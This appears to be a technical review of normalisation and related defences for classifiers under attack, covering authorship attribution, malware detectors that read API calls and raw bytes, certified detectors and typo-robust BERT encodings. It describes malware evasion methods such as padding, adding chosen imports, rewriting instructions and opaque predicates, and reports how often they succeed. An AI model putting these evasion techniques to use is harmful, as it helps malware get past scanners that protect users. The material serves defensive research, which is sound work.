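Wang and colleagues prove that merging equivalence groups never lowers the best achievable robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier f has the highest possible robust accuracy but gives different answers for x and z, which are in the same group. Now change its answer for z to match its answer for x, and compare the two versions at any input w:

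- If the attacker can turn w into x, the attacker can also continue from x to z, and the reverse is true as well. Since f gives x and z different answers, it was not robust at w in the first place, so the change cannot make things worse there.
- If the attacker can turn w into neither x nor z, the change has no effect on whether f is robust and correct at w.

The altered classifier is therefore at least as good as f. If we repeat the change for every group with conflicting answers, we get a classifier that gives one answer per group and so needs only the canonical form as input.

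The theorem compares the best possible classifiers, not classifiers learned from limited data. It also gives no protection against one-way changes, since an attacker can still turn x into z₁ or z₂.

### A simpler problem to learn

Normalisation can also allow a simpler classifier to do the job. Wang and colleagues show this with five library calls, here named A, A′, B, C and D, of which A and A′ are interchangeable. A program is malicious if it uses any of these combinations, where A may be replaced by A′:

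- B and C
- A and B
- A, C and D

A linear classifier gives each call a weight and flags a program if the weights of its calls add up to more than a threshold. No choice of weights classifies every program correctly. The program with A′ and B is malicious, while the one with B and D is harmless, so A′ must weigh more than D. But the program with A, C and D is malicious, while the one with A, A′ and C is harmless, so D must weigh more than A′.

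Programs that use both A and A′ cause the problem because the classifier counts the same function twice. If a normaliser replaces the two with a single feature A, which records whether the program uses either, a linear classifier can separate malicious programs from harmless ones with a threshold of 1 and the weights A = 0.4, B = 0.7, C = 0.5 and D = 0.2. The three malicious combinations score 1.2, 1.1 and 1.1, while the highest-scoring harmless combinations, B with D and A with C, score 0.9.

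### Lowering a score until no rule applies

For source code, Wang and colleagues built a normaliser that works towards a low score. The score counts 16 syntactic features, such as "for" loops, printing commands in the style of the older language C, and Boolean constants. The normaliser contains only rules that lower the score:

| Feature that adds to the score | Rule that removes it |
|---|---|
| "for" loop | Rewrite it as a "while" loop |
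| C-style input or output | Use the C++ equivalent |
| Boolean constant | Write it as a number |
| Type name defined by the programmer | Replace it with the original type |
| Unused function or variable | Delete it |
| Missing "return" at the end of the main function | Add it |

The attacker can also turn "while" loops into "for" loops, but the normaliser omits that rule because it would raise the score. Applying any of the remaining rules lowers the score by one, and the score cannot fall below zero. A program with two "for" loops, three C-style printing commands and one Boolean constant has a starting score of 6, so the normaliser finishes after at most six steps.

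This ensures termination but not confluence, so two equivalent programs may still end in different forms. Wang and colleagues call the result an approximate normal form.

They also intended every rule to have a reverse among the attacker's transformations, which would keep N(x) in the same equivalence group as x, but their published list doesn't quite achieve this. It includes deleting an unused function, turning an array into a C++ vector and changing a "float" to the more precise "double", but not the reverse of any of these changes. The normaliser therefore merges some programs that are not in the same group, so the theorem about equivalence groups does not strictly apply to it.

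### Adding adversarial training for one-way changes

Adversarial training can deal with the changes that are too costly to normalise. The combined method first converts every training example to its canonical form and then attacks that form:

min over f of max over A of Σ ℓ(f, A(N(x)), y)

The classifier's guarantee still holds for changes within an equivalence group. The search for damaging variants also becomes much smaller, because it can skip the kⁿ ways of substituting one call for another.

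An early version of the preprint tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The attacker could make slight changes to the pixels and then shift all the colours by the same amount around the colour circle. A shift may turn a red car green, but people can still recognise most objects. The normaliser undid the shift by rotating the colours until the top-left pixel had a fixed hue, and adversarial training defended against the pixel changes.

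| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under both attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised, then adversarially trained on pixel changes | 73.4% | 54.9% |
| Adversarially trained on both attacks | 73.7% | 50.0% |
| Adversarially trained on pixel changes only | 78.6% | 28.5% |

The normaliser added about five percentage points of robust accuracy with almost no trade-off. However, it depends on a single pixel. If that pixel is nearly grey, a slight change to it can shift its hue greatly, and the normaliser will then shift the hue of the whole picture. The experiment did not include an attack designed to exploit this.

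### Identifying the authors of programs

Wang and colleagues first tested normalisation without adversarial training, on classifiers that identify who wrote a program. Programmers have habits, such as a preference for one kind of loop, and a classifier can learn to recognise these habits in code. In 2019 Erwin Quiring, Alwin Maier and Konrad Rieck showed that an attacker could mislead such classifiers by changing the signs of these habits in the code without changing what the program does.

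The data consisted of 1,632 C++ files from Google Code Jam, a programming contest, with 204 authors each solving the same eight problems. The researchers trained the classifiers on seven problems and tested them on the eighth, repeating this until they had tested on every problem. Random guessing would identify the right author about 0.5% of the time.

Quiring and colleagues' attack uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of transformations, checks how much each sequence misleads the classifier, and spends more effort on the promising ones. The attack has 42 transformations, and the normaliser handled 35 of them. The other seven either inline functions (copy the body of a function to the places that call it) or rename functions and variables. Wang and colleagues left out inlining because it can break other files in a large project that use the same function. They left out renaming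 because an attacker can copy another programmer's preferred names, and removing all such names would also remove good evidence of who the author is.

They tested a random forest and an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences:

| Attack | Normalised LSTM | Normalised random forest | Adversarially trained LSTM | Plain LSTM | Plain random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 76.1% | 76.7% | 88.4% | 90.4% |
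| 35 transformations, ignoring the normaliser | 73.7% | 72.3% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 13.2% |
| 35 transformations, planned around the normaliser | 71.2% | 70.5% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 13.2% |
| All 42, planned around the normaliser | 49.9% | 37.3% | 25.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

In the planned attacks, the search software normalised every variant it tried and used the classifier's output on the normalised version to choose its next step. When the attack used only the 35 transformations, the normalised LSTM still identified the author 71.2% of the time, compared with 21.1% for the plain LSTM.

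An exact normaliser would have kept the accuracy at 78.7%, so the drop of 7.5 points comes entirely from variants that the normaliser failed to reduce to the same form as the original programs. The preprint also reports how much an attack with all 42 transformations changed the features that the classifier received. The average change was 61.4% of the size of the original features for the plain LSTM and 14.3% for the normalised one.

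#### The figure for all 42 transformations

The 49.9% figure is less certain than the other results. A later version of the preprint gives the same figure for a narrower attack, which starts from the normal form and uses only the seven transformations that the normaliser doesn't handle. The final paper describes an attack with all 42 transformations, and says that the search mostly chose those seven. The difference affects the comparison with the plain LSTM, which scored 0.9% against all 42 but 21.1% against the seven alone.

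On either description, 49.9% is an upper limit on the robust accuracy for these files, because a more thorough search could find further variants, such as ones that combine renaming with changes the normaliser misses. The results also varied between the eight problems, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for the LSTM and 13.3 for the random forest.

#### Is the loss of accuracy worthwhile?

Without an attack, normalisation lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 9.7 points and the random forest's by 14.3. Wang and colleagues consider this worthwhile if a sizable share of inputs comes from attackers. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how large that share must be. If a share p of the files has been attacked with the 35 transformations, the expected accuracies are

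normalised LSTM: 78.7 − 7.5p
plain LSTM: 88.4 − 67.3p

The two classifiers are equally accurate when p = 9.7 / 59.8, or about 0.16. The normalised LSTM is therefore more accurate overall if attackers have altered more than about one file in six. This threshold is almost the same with the figures for all 42 transformations. In a contest where few people disguise their style, the plain classifier would be the better choice, unless the disguised files matter much more than the others.

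#### The comparison with adversarial training

The adversarially trained LSTM did much worse than the normalised one under attack, but Wang and colleagues had to train it against a weakened version of the search. They cut the maximum depth from 25 steps to 5 and the random trials at each point from 50 to 10. They also started from an already trained classifier and generated new attacks only once per pass through the data. Training still took more than 20 days on a machine with 72 processor cores, whereas normalising the whole collection and training the plain classifier each took less than 12 hours.

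The resulting classifier scored about 60% against the weakened attack and 30.8% against the full one, which shows how poorly adversarial training can carry over to a stronger attacker. These results do not measure how well the method would do if the defender had the resources to train against the full search.

Normalisation can also help programmers who want to stay anonymous. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that censors could use better authorship classifiers to identify who wrote a program. But they note that programmers can run a more thorough normaliser on their code before publishing it, which removes the traces of personal habits that the classifier uses.

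### Detecting malware by its API calls

Wang and colleagues combined normalisation with adversarial training to detect malware. Their classifiers judged Windows programs by their API calls (calls to functions that Windows and its libraries provide). The data set, Sleipnir, covers 34,995 malicious and 19,696 harmless programs. It describes each program by a list of 22,761 ones and zeros, one for each API call, which record whether the program uses that call. The researchers drew 19,000 programs of each kind, trained the classifiers on 60% of them, and divided the rest equally between tuning and testing.

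An attacker could add calls, which changes zeros to ones, or replace a call with an equivalent one. The researchers identified nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent calls from their names:

- functions with the same name in different libraries, such as "memcpy", which several versions of the C library contain
- functions with and without the ending "Ex", which marks an extended version
- functions with and without the endings "A" and "W", which mark versions for different kinds of text
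- functions with and without the ending "_s", which marks a more secure version

About 500 groups have more than two members, and the largest has 23. The normaliser replaces each group with a single feature, which is 1 if the program uses any call in the group. Suppose a program uses the first of three versions of "memcpy", so its entries are 1, 0, 0. An attacker might change them to 0, 1, 1, but the normaliser turns both sets of entries into a single 1. Any substitution within a listed group leaves the normalised input unchanged.

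Adding calls is a one-way change, so the researchers used adversarial training to defend against it. They compared the combined detector with three others, including one that Abdullah Al-Dujaili and colleagues had trained only against added calls and published with the data in 2018.

| Detector | Malware missed, no attack | Malware missed, under attack | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
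| Normalised, then adversarially trained on added calls | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |
| Adversarially trained on both changes | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Al-Dujaili and colleagues' detector | 6.4% | 89.9% | 10.7% |
| No defence | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |

The researchers ran three attacks on each malicious sample and counted an evasion if any of them got it past the detector. The attack by Al-Dujaili and colleagues only adds calls. The other two attacks are new. One uses gradients to estimate which additions and substitutions would help most, applies the best ones and repeats. The other searches each group of equivalent calls for the most damaging combination, then merges the results.

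The search by groups caused most of the evasions of the detector that relied on adversarial training alone. The search was too slow to include in training, so that detector was never trained on it. The normalised detector did not need such training, because the choice of calls within a group cannot change its input. The theory predicts this advantage, but the most damaging attack in the test was also one that the normaliser is designed to cancel.

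The rise from 5.0% to 5.5% is weaker evidence than the guarantee for substitutions. The detector's resistance to added calls comes from adversarial training, and another attack might add calls more effectively.

### Limits of the malware experiment

Wang and colleagues' attacks changed lists of ones and zeros, not working programs. They may be unrealistically strong, because some of the changes might be difficult to make in a real program. For example, an "Ex" function may offer options that the plain version lacks, so a program that depends on them cannot simply switch. The attacks may also be too weak in other respects, because real malware can hide its API calls altogether, as packers commonly do. The list for such a program would be misleading before the normaliser received it.

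The groups also depend on the researchers' knowledge of how Windows functions are named. If two functions do the same job but have unrelated names, the normaliser does not merge them, and the guarantee does not cover replacing one with the other. Wang and colleagues listed finding such equivalences automatically as future work.

False alarms would be a more immediate problem in practice. Suppose a scanner examines 100,000 programs, of which 1,000 are malicious. The normalised detector would find 950 of the malicious ones but also flag about 11,800 harmless programs, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. Normalisation and adversarial training cause only a small part of these false alarms, since the undefended detector already flags 10% of harmless programs. API calls alone evidently don't separate malware from other software well enough, so a product would have to combine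 them with other evidence.

The same researchers designed the defence and two of the three attacks. Attacks by people who want the defence to fail would be a harder test. No other group appears to have repeated the malware or authorship experiment.

### Learning which features to merge

Gimenez and colleagues have since developed a method that finds interchangeable calls from examples of attacks, so that no expert has to list them. Their detector, ERDALT, begins with a layer that computes weighted sums of a program's features. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to "CreateFile" with one to "CreateFileEx". The count of the first falls by one and that of the second rises by one. Training pushes the layer towards weights for which no known attack can lower any of the sums. Since the attacker could also make the opposite replacement, the two weights have to be equal:

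- Replacing CreateFile with CreateFileEx changes a sum by (weight of CreateFileEx) − (weight of CreateFile), which must not be negative.
- The opposite replacement changes it by (weight of CreateFile) − (weight of CreateFileEx), which must not be negative either.

The layer therefore counts the two calls together, much as Wang and colleagues' normaliser merges them. In the rest of the detector, a higher sum can never make a program look more harmless, which also protects the detector against added content.

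Gimenez and colleagues tested their detectors on actual Windows files, running eight existing attacks on each of 200 malware samples. An ordinary neural network withstood all eight attacks on 82% of the samples, and ERDALT on 96%. ERDALT also separated malicious from harmless files slightly better than the ordinary network. But adversarial training was about as robust, at roughly 95%, and with other kinds of classifier it separated the files better than ERDALT did.

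Adversarial training looks much stronger here than in Wang and colleagues' malware experiment, probably because the training and test attacks here came from the same software package. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, most evasions came from an attack left out of training. ERDALT has a similar weakness because it can only learn to merge calls that its example attacks have swapped for each other, whereas an expert can list an equivalence before any attacker has used it.

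Later researchers used language models to identify authors. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 204 authors and against the same tree-search attack. When the prompt warned the models about deliberate changes, they identified the author up to 70% of the time, close to the normalised LSTM's 71.2%. The two figures do not show which approach is better, because the 2025 tests included neither a normaliser nor an attack planned around one.

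*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) measured which features of a program each model relied on. Several smaller models relied about equally on many kinds of features, while larger ones relied mostly on a few, such as variable names or language keywords. The paper concluded that a model's robustness depends on which features it uses, and not on its size alone. A normaliser can stop a model from relying on the features it covers. If it turns every loop into a "while" loop, for example, the model cannot rely on the choice between "for" and "while".

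## Attacks on malware classifiers that normalisation does not cover

Wang and colleagues' normaliser merges API calls that do the same job, but it cannot remove added ones, so they used adversarial training to handle those. Additions are the largest gap in normalisation for malware classifiers, because a program can contain a lot of extra material without behaving differently. Gimenez and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a Windows program automatically. By contrast, removing an import from a program's import table usually requires the source code.

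### Why padding is hard to remove

Several early attacks on malware classifiers padded a program with bytes at the end of the file or between its sections, where the computer never runs them. The natural canonical form of a padded program is the same program without the padding, which a normaliser can sometimes produce. Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2019) confirmed in *Malware Makeover* that a defender can stop these attacks by removing the added bytes before classification.

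Unused imports are harder to remove. A defender can search the program for calls to an imported function and delete the import if there are none, but some programs work out a function's address only as they run, so this search can miss calls. An attacker can also add a call to the function behind an opaque predicate, so that the call never runs but the normaliser cannot safely delete it.

The attacker can also add calls that run but serve no purpose, such as requesting the time from Windows and ignoring the result. Harmless programs make such calls too. A normaliser that deletes only what it can prove useless leaves most of this padding in place. One that deletes everything doubtful will also delete calls that the malware needs, which the classifier could have used as evidence.

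### Choosing what to add

In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) measured how many added imports it takes to mislead a classifier. They represented each of 3,799 Windows programs as 2,713 ones and zeros, each recording whether the program imports a particular function. Their detector combined four classifiers and labelled each program as malware or as one of five harmless categories, such as office tools. The attacker knew the features and had similar training data, but did not know the detector's parameters.

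The attack identifies the harmless category that each malicious program most resembles. A generative model then selects imports that should move the program into that category. The researchers compared this with adding the category's most common imports and with adding imports at random. The detector found 87.5% of the malware before any imports were added.

| Imports added | Malware detected, imports chosen by the model | Malware detected, most common imports | Malware detected, random imports |
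|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

Random imports had almost no effect, so a defender who tests a classifier with random padding will greatly overestimate its robustness. The 30.0% figure is an average over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

The researchers also added 50 imports to each of ten real malware files and submitted them to VirusTotal. The average number of scanners that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. They did not submit files rebuilt with random imports, so rebuilding the files, rather than the choice of imports, may explain part of the drop.

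#### REPLICANT

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Android malware detectors that adds pieces of code from harmless apps to malicious apps. The attack software learns by trial and error which piece to add next and when to submit the result to the detector. It practises on a substitute detector that the attacker has trained. The real detector returns only "malicious" or "harmless", and the attacker may submit each app up to 20 times.

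The researchers tested 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, using seven types of classifier and three sets of features. On average, 78.8% of the malware evaded the target. When the substitute and target shared a classifier type and feature set, 96.6% evaded it, after an average of 3.6 submissions. Adding pieces at random succeeded 59.4% of the time across all combinations. Random additions probably did better here than in the import experiment because every piece came from a harmless app and the attacker could try repeatedly.

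One of the three feature sets, APIGraph, groups API calls with similar functions, much as Wang and colleagues' normaliser does. With matching substitutes, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time against APIGraph and 98.8% against the ordinary features on which it builds. APIGraph was designed to keep detectors accurate as Android changes, not to stop evasion, but the result suggests that merging equivalent calls gives almost no protection against additions. The researchers calculated these figures from each piece of code's precomputed effect on the features, rather than by rebuilding and running every app.

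#### Tarallo

Running the malware and recording its behaviour does not prevent evasion, because an attacker can add behaviour too. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) attacks neural networks that examine the sequence of API calls a program makes in a sandbox. It inserts harmless calls at the positions where they affect the network most. On one collection of malware, it needed 27 extra calls on average, compared with 202 for an earlier attack.

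Malware often behaves differently from one run to the next, so added calls that disguise one recording may fail to disguise another. The researchers therefore used several recordings to choose which calls to add, then modified the files and ran them again. When the attacker had a copy of the detector, between 57% and 99% of these runs evaded it, depending on the settings. The 99% comes from only 73 runs, in which the attack had very few kinds of call to choose from. Against a different detector, which the attacker had not studied, 47% to 63% of runs succeeded. The researchers had set that detector to flag at least 10% of harmless programs, which is unusually high. At its recommended setting, it had failed to recognise the original malware.

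A normaliser for recorded behaviour could delete calls that have no effect, which Digregorio and colleagues propose as future work. It would have to determine whether the program uses the result of each call. An attacker could respond by making the program use the results in some trivial way.

### Rewriting programs that a classifier reads as raw bytes

Some neural networks classify a program directly from its bytes, without expert-chosen features. Lucas, Sharif and colleagues attacked three such networks by rewriting instructions that the program actually uses. Their software can, for example, replace "add 16" with "subtract −16", swap registers, or reorder instructions that do not depend on each other. It can also move code to another part of the file, put a jump in its place and fill the rest of the gap with instructions that do nothing.

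Many of these changes have a canonical form. Christodorescu and colleagues' normaliser, for instance, removes superfluous jumps and junk code. The danger of the attack comes from selecting the changes, since rewriting the programs at random did not fool the networks.

A network represents the bytes of a program as a list of numbers, x. Let ℓ(x) be the loss and g its gradient at x. If rewriting one function changes x by δ, then

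ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g · δ.

The attack tries a random rewriting of each function and keeps it only if g · δ is positive, since the loss should then rise. It repeats this until the network classifies the program as harmless or the attack reaches its limit. An attacker who cannot calculate the gradient can instead keep any change that lowers the network's reported probability of malware.

The attack's success rate was often close to 100%, and reached 85% against some commercial scanners. Lucas and colleagues then tested several defences, including normalising programs before classification. Some stopped over 80% of attempts, but none stopped the most effective version of the attack. The researchers also expected an adaptive attacker to get around the defences that had worked. For instance, a normaliser that replaces interchangeable instructions with one standard form still leaves moved code where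 the attacker put it.

*On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests the same attack against three detectors: a network that reads raw bytes, a random forest and a method that compares hashes of parts of the file. Programs rewritten to evade one detector usually failed to evade the others, so a majority vote gave considerable protection. An attacker could target all three at once, but this would require more changes, and the researchers found that a classifier can learn to recognise heavily rewritten files.

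#### Adversarial training

Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained neural-network malware classifiers on rewritten programs in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023). Adding randomly altered programs to the training data did not stop the strongest attacks, but in most cases training on a less computationally demanding version of an attack helped against the full version. In the best case, one attack's success rate fell from 90% to 5%, according to CPS-VO's summary of the project, *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023). The title of a follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, suggests that this kind of training could take months.

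This protection can fail when an attacker has harmless code that the detector was not trained on. In experiments from 2026, McFadden and colleagues trained Android detectors on half of the available pieces of harmless code. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full collection succeeded 91.3% of the time. The defender therefore has to retrain whenever attackers find new code to add.

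### What a fair adaptive test requires

Image researchers have already learned how misleading a weak test can be. Many proposed filtering an image before classification, for example by rounding its colour values, hoping to remove an attacker's changes. These filters did well against existing attacks, but in 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that several such defences had only hidden the gradient from the attacker. A tiny change to a pixel usually does not change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and does not show the attacker how to alter the pixel. Athalye and colleagues used the real filter to get the classifier's answer and a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. If the filter was random, they averaged over many runs. With these changes, the attacks worked again.

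Trying equivalent variants of an input fails against an exact canonical form, because they all reach the classifier as the same string. A lossy filter removes some detail but leaves some variants distinct, so the attacker only has to find a change that remains after filtering.

A fair test of a normaliser therefore has to meet several conditions:

- **The attack runs through the normaliser.** Wang and colleagues' planned attacks on authorship classifiers worked this way.
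- **The attacker may use changes that the normaliser does not undo.** The modified program must still work, which the researchers should check by running it.
- **The attacker may target the normaliser itself.** Examples include input that it converts incorrectly, a calculation that outlasts its time limit, and a file that reaches the wrong unpacker.
- **Stronger attacks do at least as well as weaker ones.** An attacker who knows the defence can always use an attack that ignores it. If the informed attack does worse, the researchers have designed it badly or stopped it too early.

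McFadden and colleagues say that a realistic malware attack must survive preprocessing, among other conditions, so attackers should already expect some cleaning of their files.

#### A defence based on rounding

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) applies rounding to malware. Its classifier describes each Windows program by 2,381 numbers. The defence rounds these numbers more coarsely when the classifier is less certain about a program, from 8 bits down to 6 or 4. Programs the classifier is uncertain about also go to a second classifier that uses simpler features.

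With b bits, the rounded value of a number x is

Q(x) = round(x / 2⁸⁻ᵇ) × 2⁸⁻ᵇ.

At 4 bits, this gives multiples of 16. The values 9 and 23 both become 16, so the attacker gains nothing by changing one to the other. But 25 becomes 32, so if the attacker raises a feature from 23 to 25, the filter turns a change of 2 into a change of 16 in the classifier's input.

The defence lowered the average success rate of attacks from 72.3% to 34.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi also tried an adaptive attack of the kind that Athalye and colleagues introduced. It succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for a standard attack not adapted to the defence. The adaptive attack was probably too weak, because they allowed it at most 50 queries per program, while one of the gradient-free attacks could make 5,000. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi instead interpreted the similar success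 rates as a sign of real robustness.

An attacker can also avoid most of the protection by finding a variant that the classifier confidently considers harmless, because the defence then keeps all 8 bits and does not consult the second classifier. These attacks did not target this weakness. The standard attack stopped as soon as the verdict changed, when a classifier tends to be least certain.

The main tests also limited how much the features could change, but malware writers have no such limit. The 34.4% figure is therefore best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve.

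### Alternatives for changes without a canonical form

| Defence | Changes it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact normalisation | Any number of reversible changes from a known list | Additions and unlisted changes |
| Adversarial training | Changes similar to the training examples, without a guarantee | New kinds of change |
| Monotone classifier | Any amount of added content that can only raise the features | Changes that lower a feature |
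| Random deletion and voting | Any edits, up to a limited number of bytes | Larger edits |

#### Monotone classifiers

A classifier is monotone if increasing a feature's value can never make a program look less suspicious. REPLICANT and the import attack only change zeros to ones, so neither can get malware past a monotone classifier that uses those features. However, such a classifier has to ignore every sign that a program is harmless, such as an import typical of office software.

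The restriction has to apply to the whole classifier. An earlier defence allowed only non-negative weights in the last layer of a neural network. Lucas, Sharif and colleagues found that these networks were as vulnerable to an existing attack as undefended ones, because adding something to the input can still lower a value in a deeper layer.

The features must also be monotone. EMBER, a widely used set of features for Windows programs, includes the share of each byte value in a file. If a byte value makes up 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes, an attacker can lower its share from 10% to 5% by adding 1,000 other bytes. Gimenez and colleagues therefore compared EMBER with 40 features chosen to be hard for an attacker to reduce without the source code, such as the numbers of sections and imported functions. The table gives the AUC (the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious program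 above a random harmless one, which is 50% for guessing) and the share of malware samples that withstood all eight attacks.

| Classifier | Features | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary network | 40 chosen features | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone network | 40 chosen features | 69.0% | 100% |
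| Random forest | 40 chosen features | 94.6% | 98.5% |

With EMBER, the monotone network was less accurate and less robust than the ordinary one. With the 40 features, both networks withstood every attack tried, but the ordinary one was far more accurate. The monotone network also has a proof of robustness that covers attacks nobody has tried yet, but the proof assumes that the attacker cannot lower any of the features. Packers can violate this assumption, because many of them replace a program's import table, which can reduce the number of imports.

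Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust detector can be expressed as a monotone detector. Here P ≤ P′ means that the attacker can turn program P into P′. A detector is robust in their sense if it flags P′ whenever it flags P and P ≤ P′. Let v(P) be 1 if the detector flags P and 0 otherwise. The attacker can never lower v, and the detector's answer rises with v, so the detector is monotone in the "latent" feature v.

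The proof uses the detector's score instead of its verdict. This requires slightly more than the paper's definition provides, since a score can fall from 0.9 to 0.8 and still be above a threshold of 0.5. The argument holds if the proof uses the verdict.

The theorem also connects monotone detectors with normalisation. If the attacker can turn P into P′ and back, then v(P) = v(P′), so a robust detector gives every program in the equivalence class the same answer, as it would if each were first reduced to a canonical form. If the attacker can turn P into P′ but not back, the answer may change from harmless to malicious but not the reverse. However, the theorem does not show how to find useful features, because v is the answer that the detector was supposed to compute. Gimenez and colleagues' ERDALT tries to learn such features from examples of attacks.

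#### Certificates from random deletion

Some detectors come with a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the verdict on a particular file. In 2023 Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues built a malware detector of this kind. It makes many copies of a file, randomly deletes most of the bytes in each one, classifies what remains and takes a majority vote.

Suppose the detector deletes each byte with probability p and would call a share q of the copies malicious. An attacker then inserts r bytes. With probability pʳ, a copy loses all the inserted bytes, and what remains is just like a copy of the original file. At least a share pʳq of the copies will therefore still count as malicious, and the verdict cannot change as long as

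pʳq > 1/2.

If p is 0.995 and q is 0.99, this holds for up to 136 inserted bytes, whatever their position or content. Similar arguments cover deleted and replaced bytes. But 136 bytes is very little for an attacker who can add a whole section to a file. Gimenez and colleagues make this objection to certificates for small changes in general, and add that Huang and colleagues' method makes the detector much less accurate.

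#### A certified detector from 2026

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, use voting with the EMBER features. They divide the features into groups of about 50 and make 50 altered copies of each program's list of features. In each copy, they set a random 20% of the groups to zero and add random noise to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. From the share of votes for the winning answer, they calculate a cautious lower estimate, p, and a radius

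R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In their example, 90 of 100 copies count as malicious, p is about 0.78 and σ is 0.3, which gives a radius of about 0.23. They state that no change to the features smaller than this can alter the verdict.

The formula comes from a theorem about noise added to every feature, and it can fail when most features receive none. Suppose a classifier flags a program whenever one particular feature is below 0.5, and the program's value is 0.49. That feature is unchanged in 72% of the copies, zero in 20% and noisy in 8%. About 96% of the copies therefore count as malicious, and with enough copies the formula gives a radius of about 0.5. If the attacker raises the feature by only 0.02, to 0.51, the unchanged copies all count as harmless and the verdict changes.

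Even if valid, a radius of 0.23 would do little to constrain a malware writer, because one of the EMBER features is file size. Unless the detector rescales that feature, adding a single byte changes it by 1, which is outside the radius.

Giri and colleagues tested the detector on malware that a metamorphic engine had rewritten. The undefended classifier still detected 99.80% of it, which left little for the defence to improve. The defence made a difference only when they also altered 10% of the feature groups at random. The undefended classifier then detected 94.77% of the malware and the defended one 99.86%. This shows that the defended classifier tolerates the kind of random damage it was trained on, but the import experiment showed that random changes are a poor substitute for changes an attacker has chosen.

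## Canonical forms for text classifiers and language models

Spam filters, moderation tools and chatbots process text that anyone can write, and a writer can express the same message in many forms. Some forms differ in their character codes. Unicode defines which sequences are equivalent, so a program can convert them to one form, such as NFC or NFKC. Differences in wording are harder to normalise. "Send the money today" and "Please transfer the funds before tonight" ask for roughly the same thing, but no standard defines whether they are equivalent or which one should be the canonical form.

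A defender also cannot simply group all the words that can replace each other, because some groups would contain words with different meanings. "Just" can replace "fair" in some sentences and "only" in others, so a group built from such links would contain both "fair" and "only".

### Grouping words that typing errors can confuse

Typing errors link words in the same way, and Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) built a normaliser for these errors in *Robust Encodings*. Their attacker can make one error in every word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbouring ones, but cannot change the first or last letter. The sentence "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 variants, and the film reviews in their tests have about 10⁹⁷ each on average.

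The normaliser, called an encoding function, works on one word at a time. It divides 100,000 common English words into groups and replaces each word with the most frequent member of its group. If a word is not on the list, the normaliser finds the listed words that one error could have turned into it, and encodes it as it would the most frequent of them. If there are none, it replaces the word with a blank marker. The researchers then train an ordinary classifier on the encoded sentences.

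They wanted the encoding to have two properties:

- **Stability:** the attacked versions of a sentence produce few distinct encodings, ideally one.
- **Fidelity:** different words keep different encodings, so that the classifier can still tell them apart.

The misspelling "abt" could come from "at" or "abet", and "abot" could come from "about" or "abet", but no misspelling could come from both "at" and "about". Suppose that "at" makes up 60% of the occurrences of these three words, "about" 30% and "abet" 10%. If each word has its own group, the normaliser turns "abt" into "at" and "abot" into "about". An attacker can therefore make "abet" come out as any of the three words, while "at" and "about" always come out as themselves. The average number of encodings per word is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

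Putting words together reduces this number but costs fidelity. For a group with total frequency s, the researchers' measure of the cost works out as

s × (1 − Σ p²),

where p is each word's share of the group. Grouping "about" with "abet" costs 0.4 × (1 − 0.75² − 0.25²) = 0.15. In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues gave stability a weight of 0.7 and fidelity 0.3, which gives these totals (lower is better):

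| Groups | Average number of encodings | Fidelity cost | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three words together | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.862 |
| Each word alone | 1.2 | 0 | 0.840 |
| "at" alone, "about" with "abet" | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.815 |

The last grouping is the best. It loses the distinction between "about" and "abet", but "abet" is rare. The researchers' program starts with each word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that improve the total most, until no merger improves it. They also tried a simpler version that puts all linked words in one group, like the connected components in Wang and colleagues' preprint.

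They tested both versions on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same thing and whether one statement follows from another. All the systems used BERT, a language model from 2018, as the classifier. The figures are averages over the six tasks.

| System | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
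|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random typing errors | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| Typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| All linked words grouped, then BERT | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Groups chosen by weighted total, then BERT | 76.1% | 71.3% |

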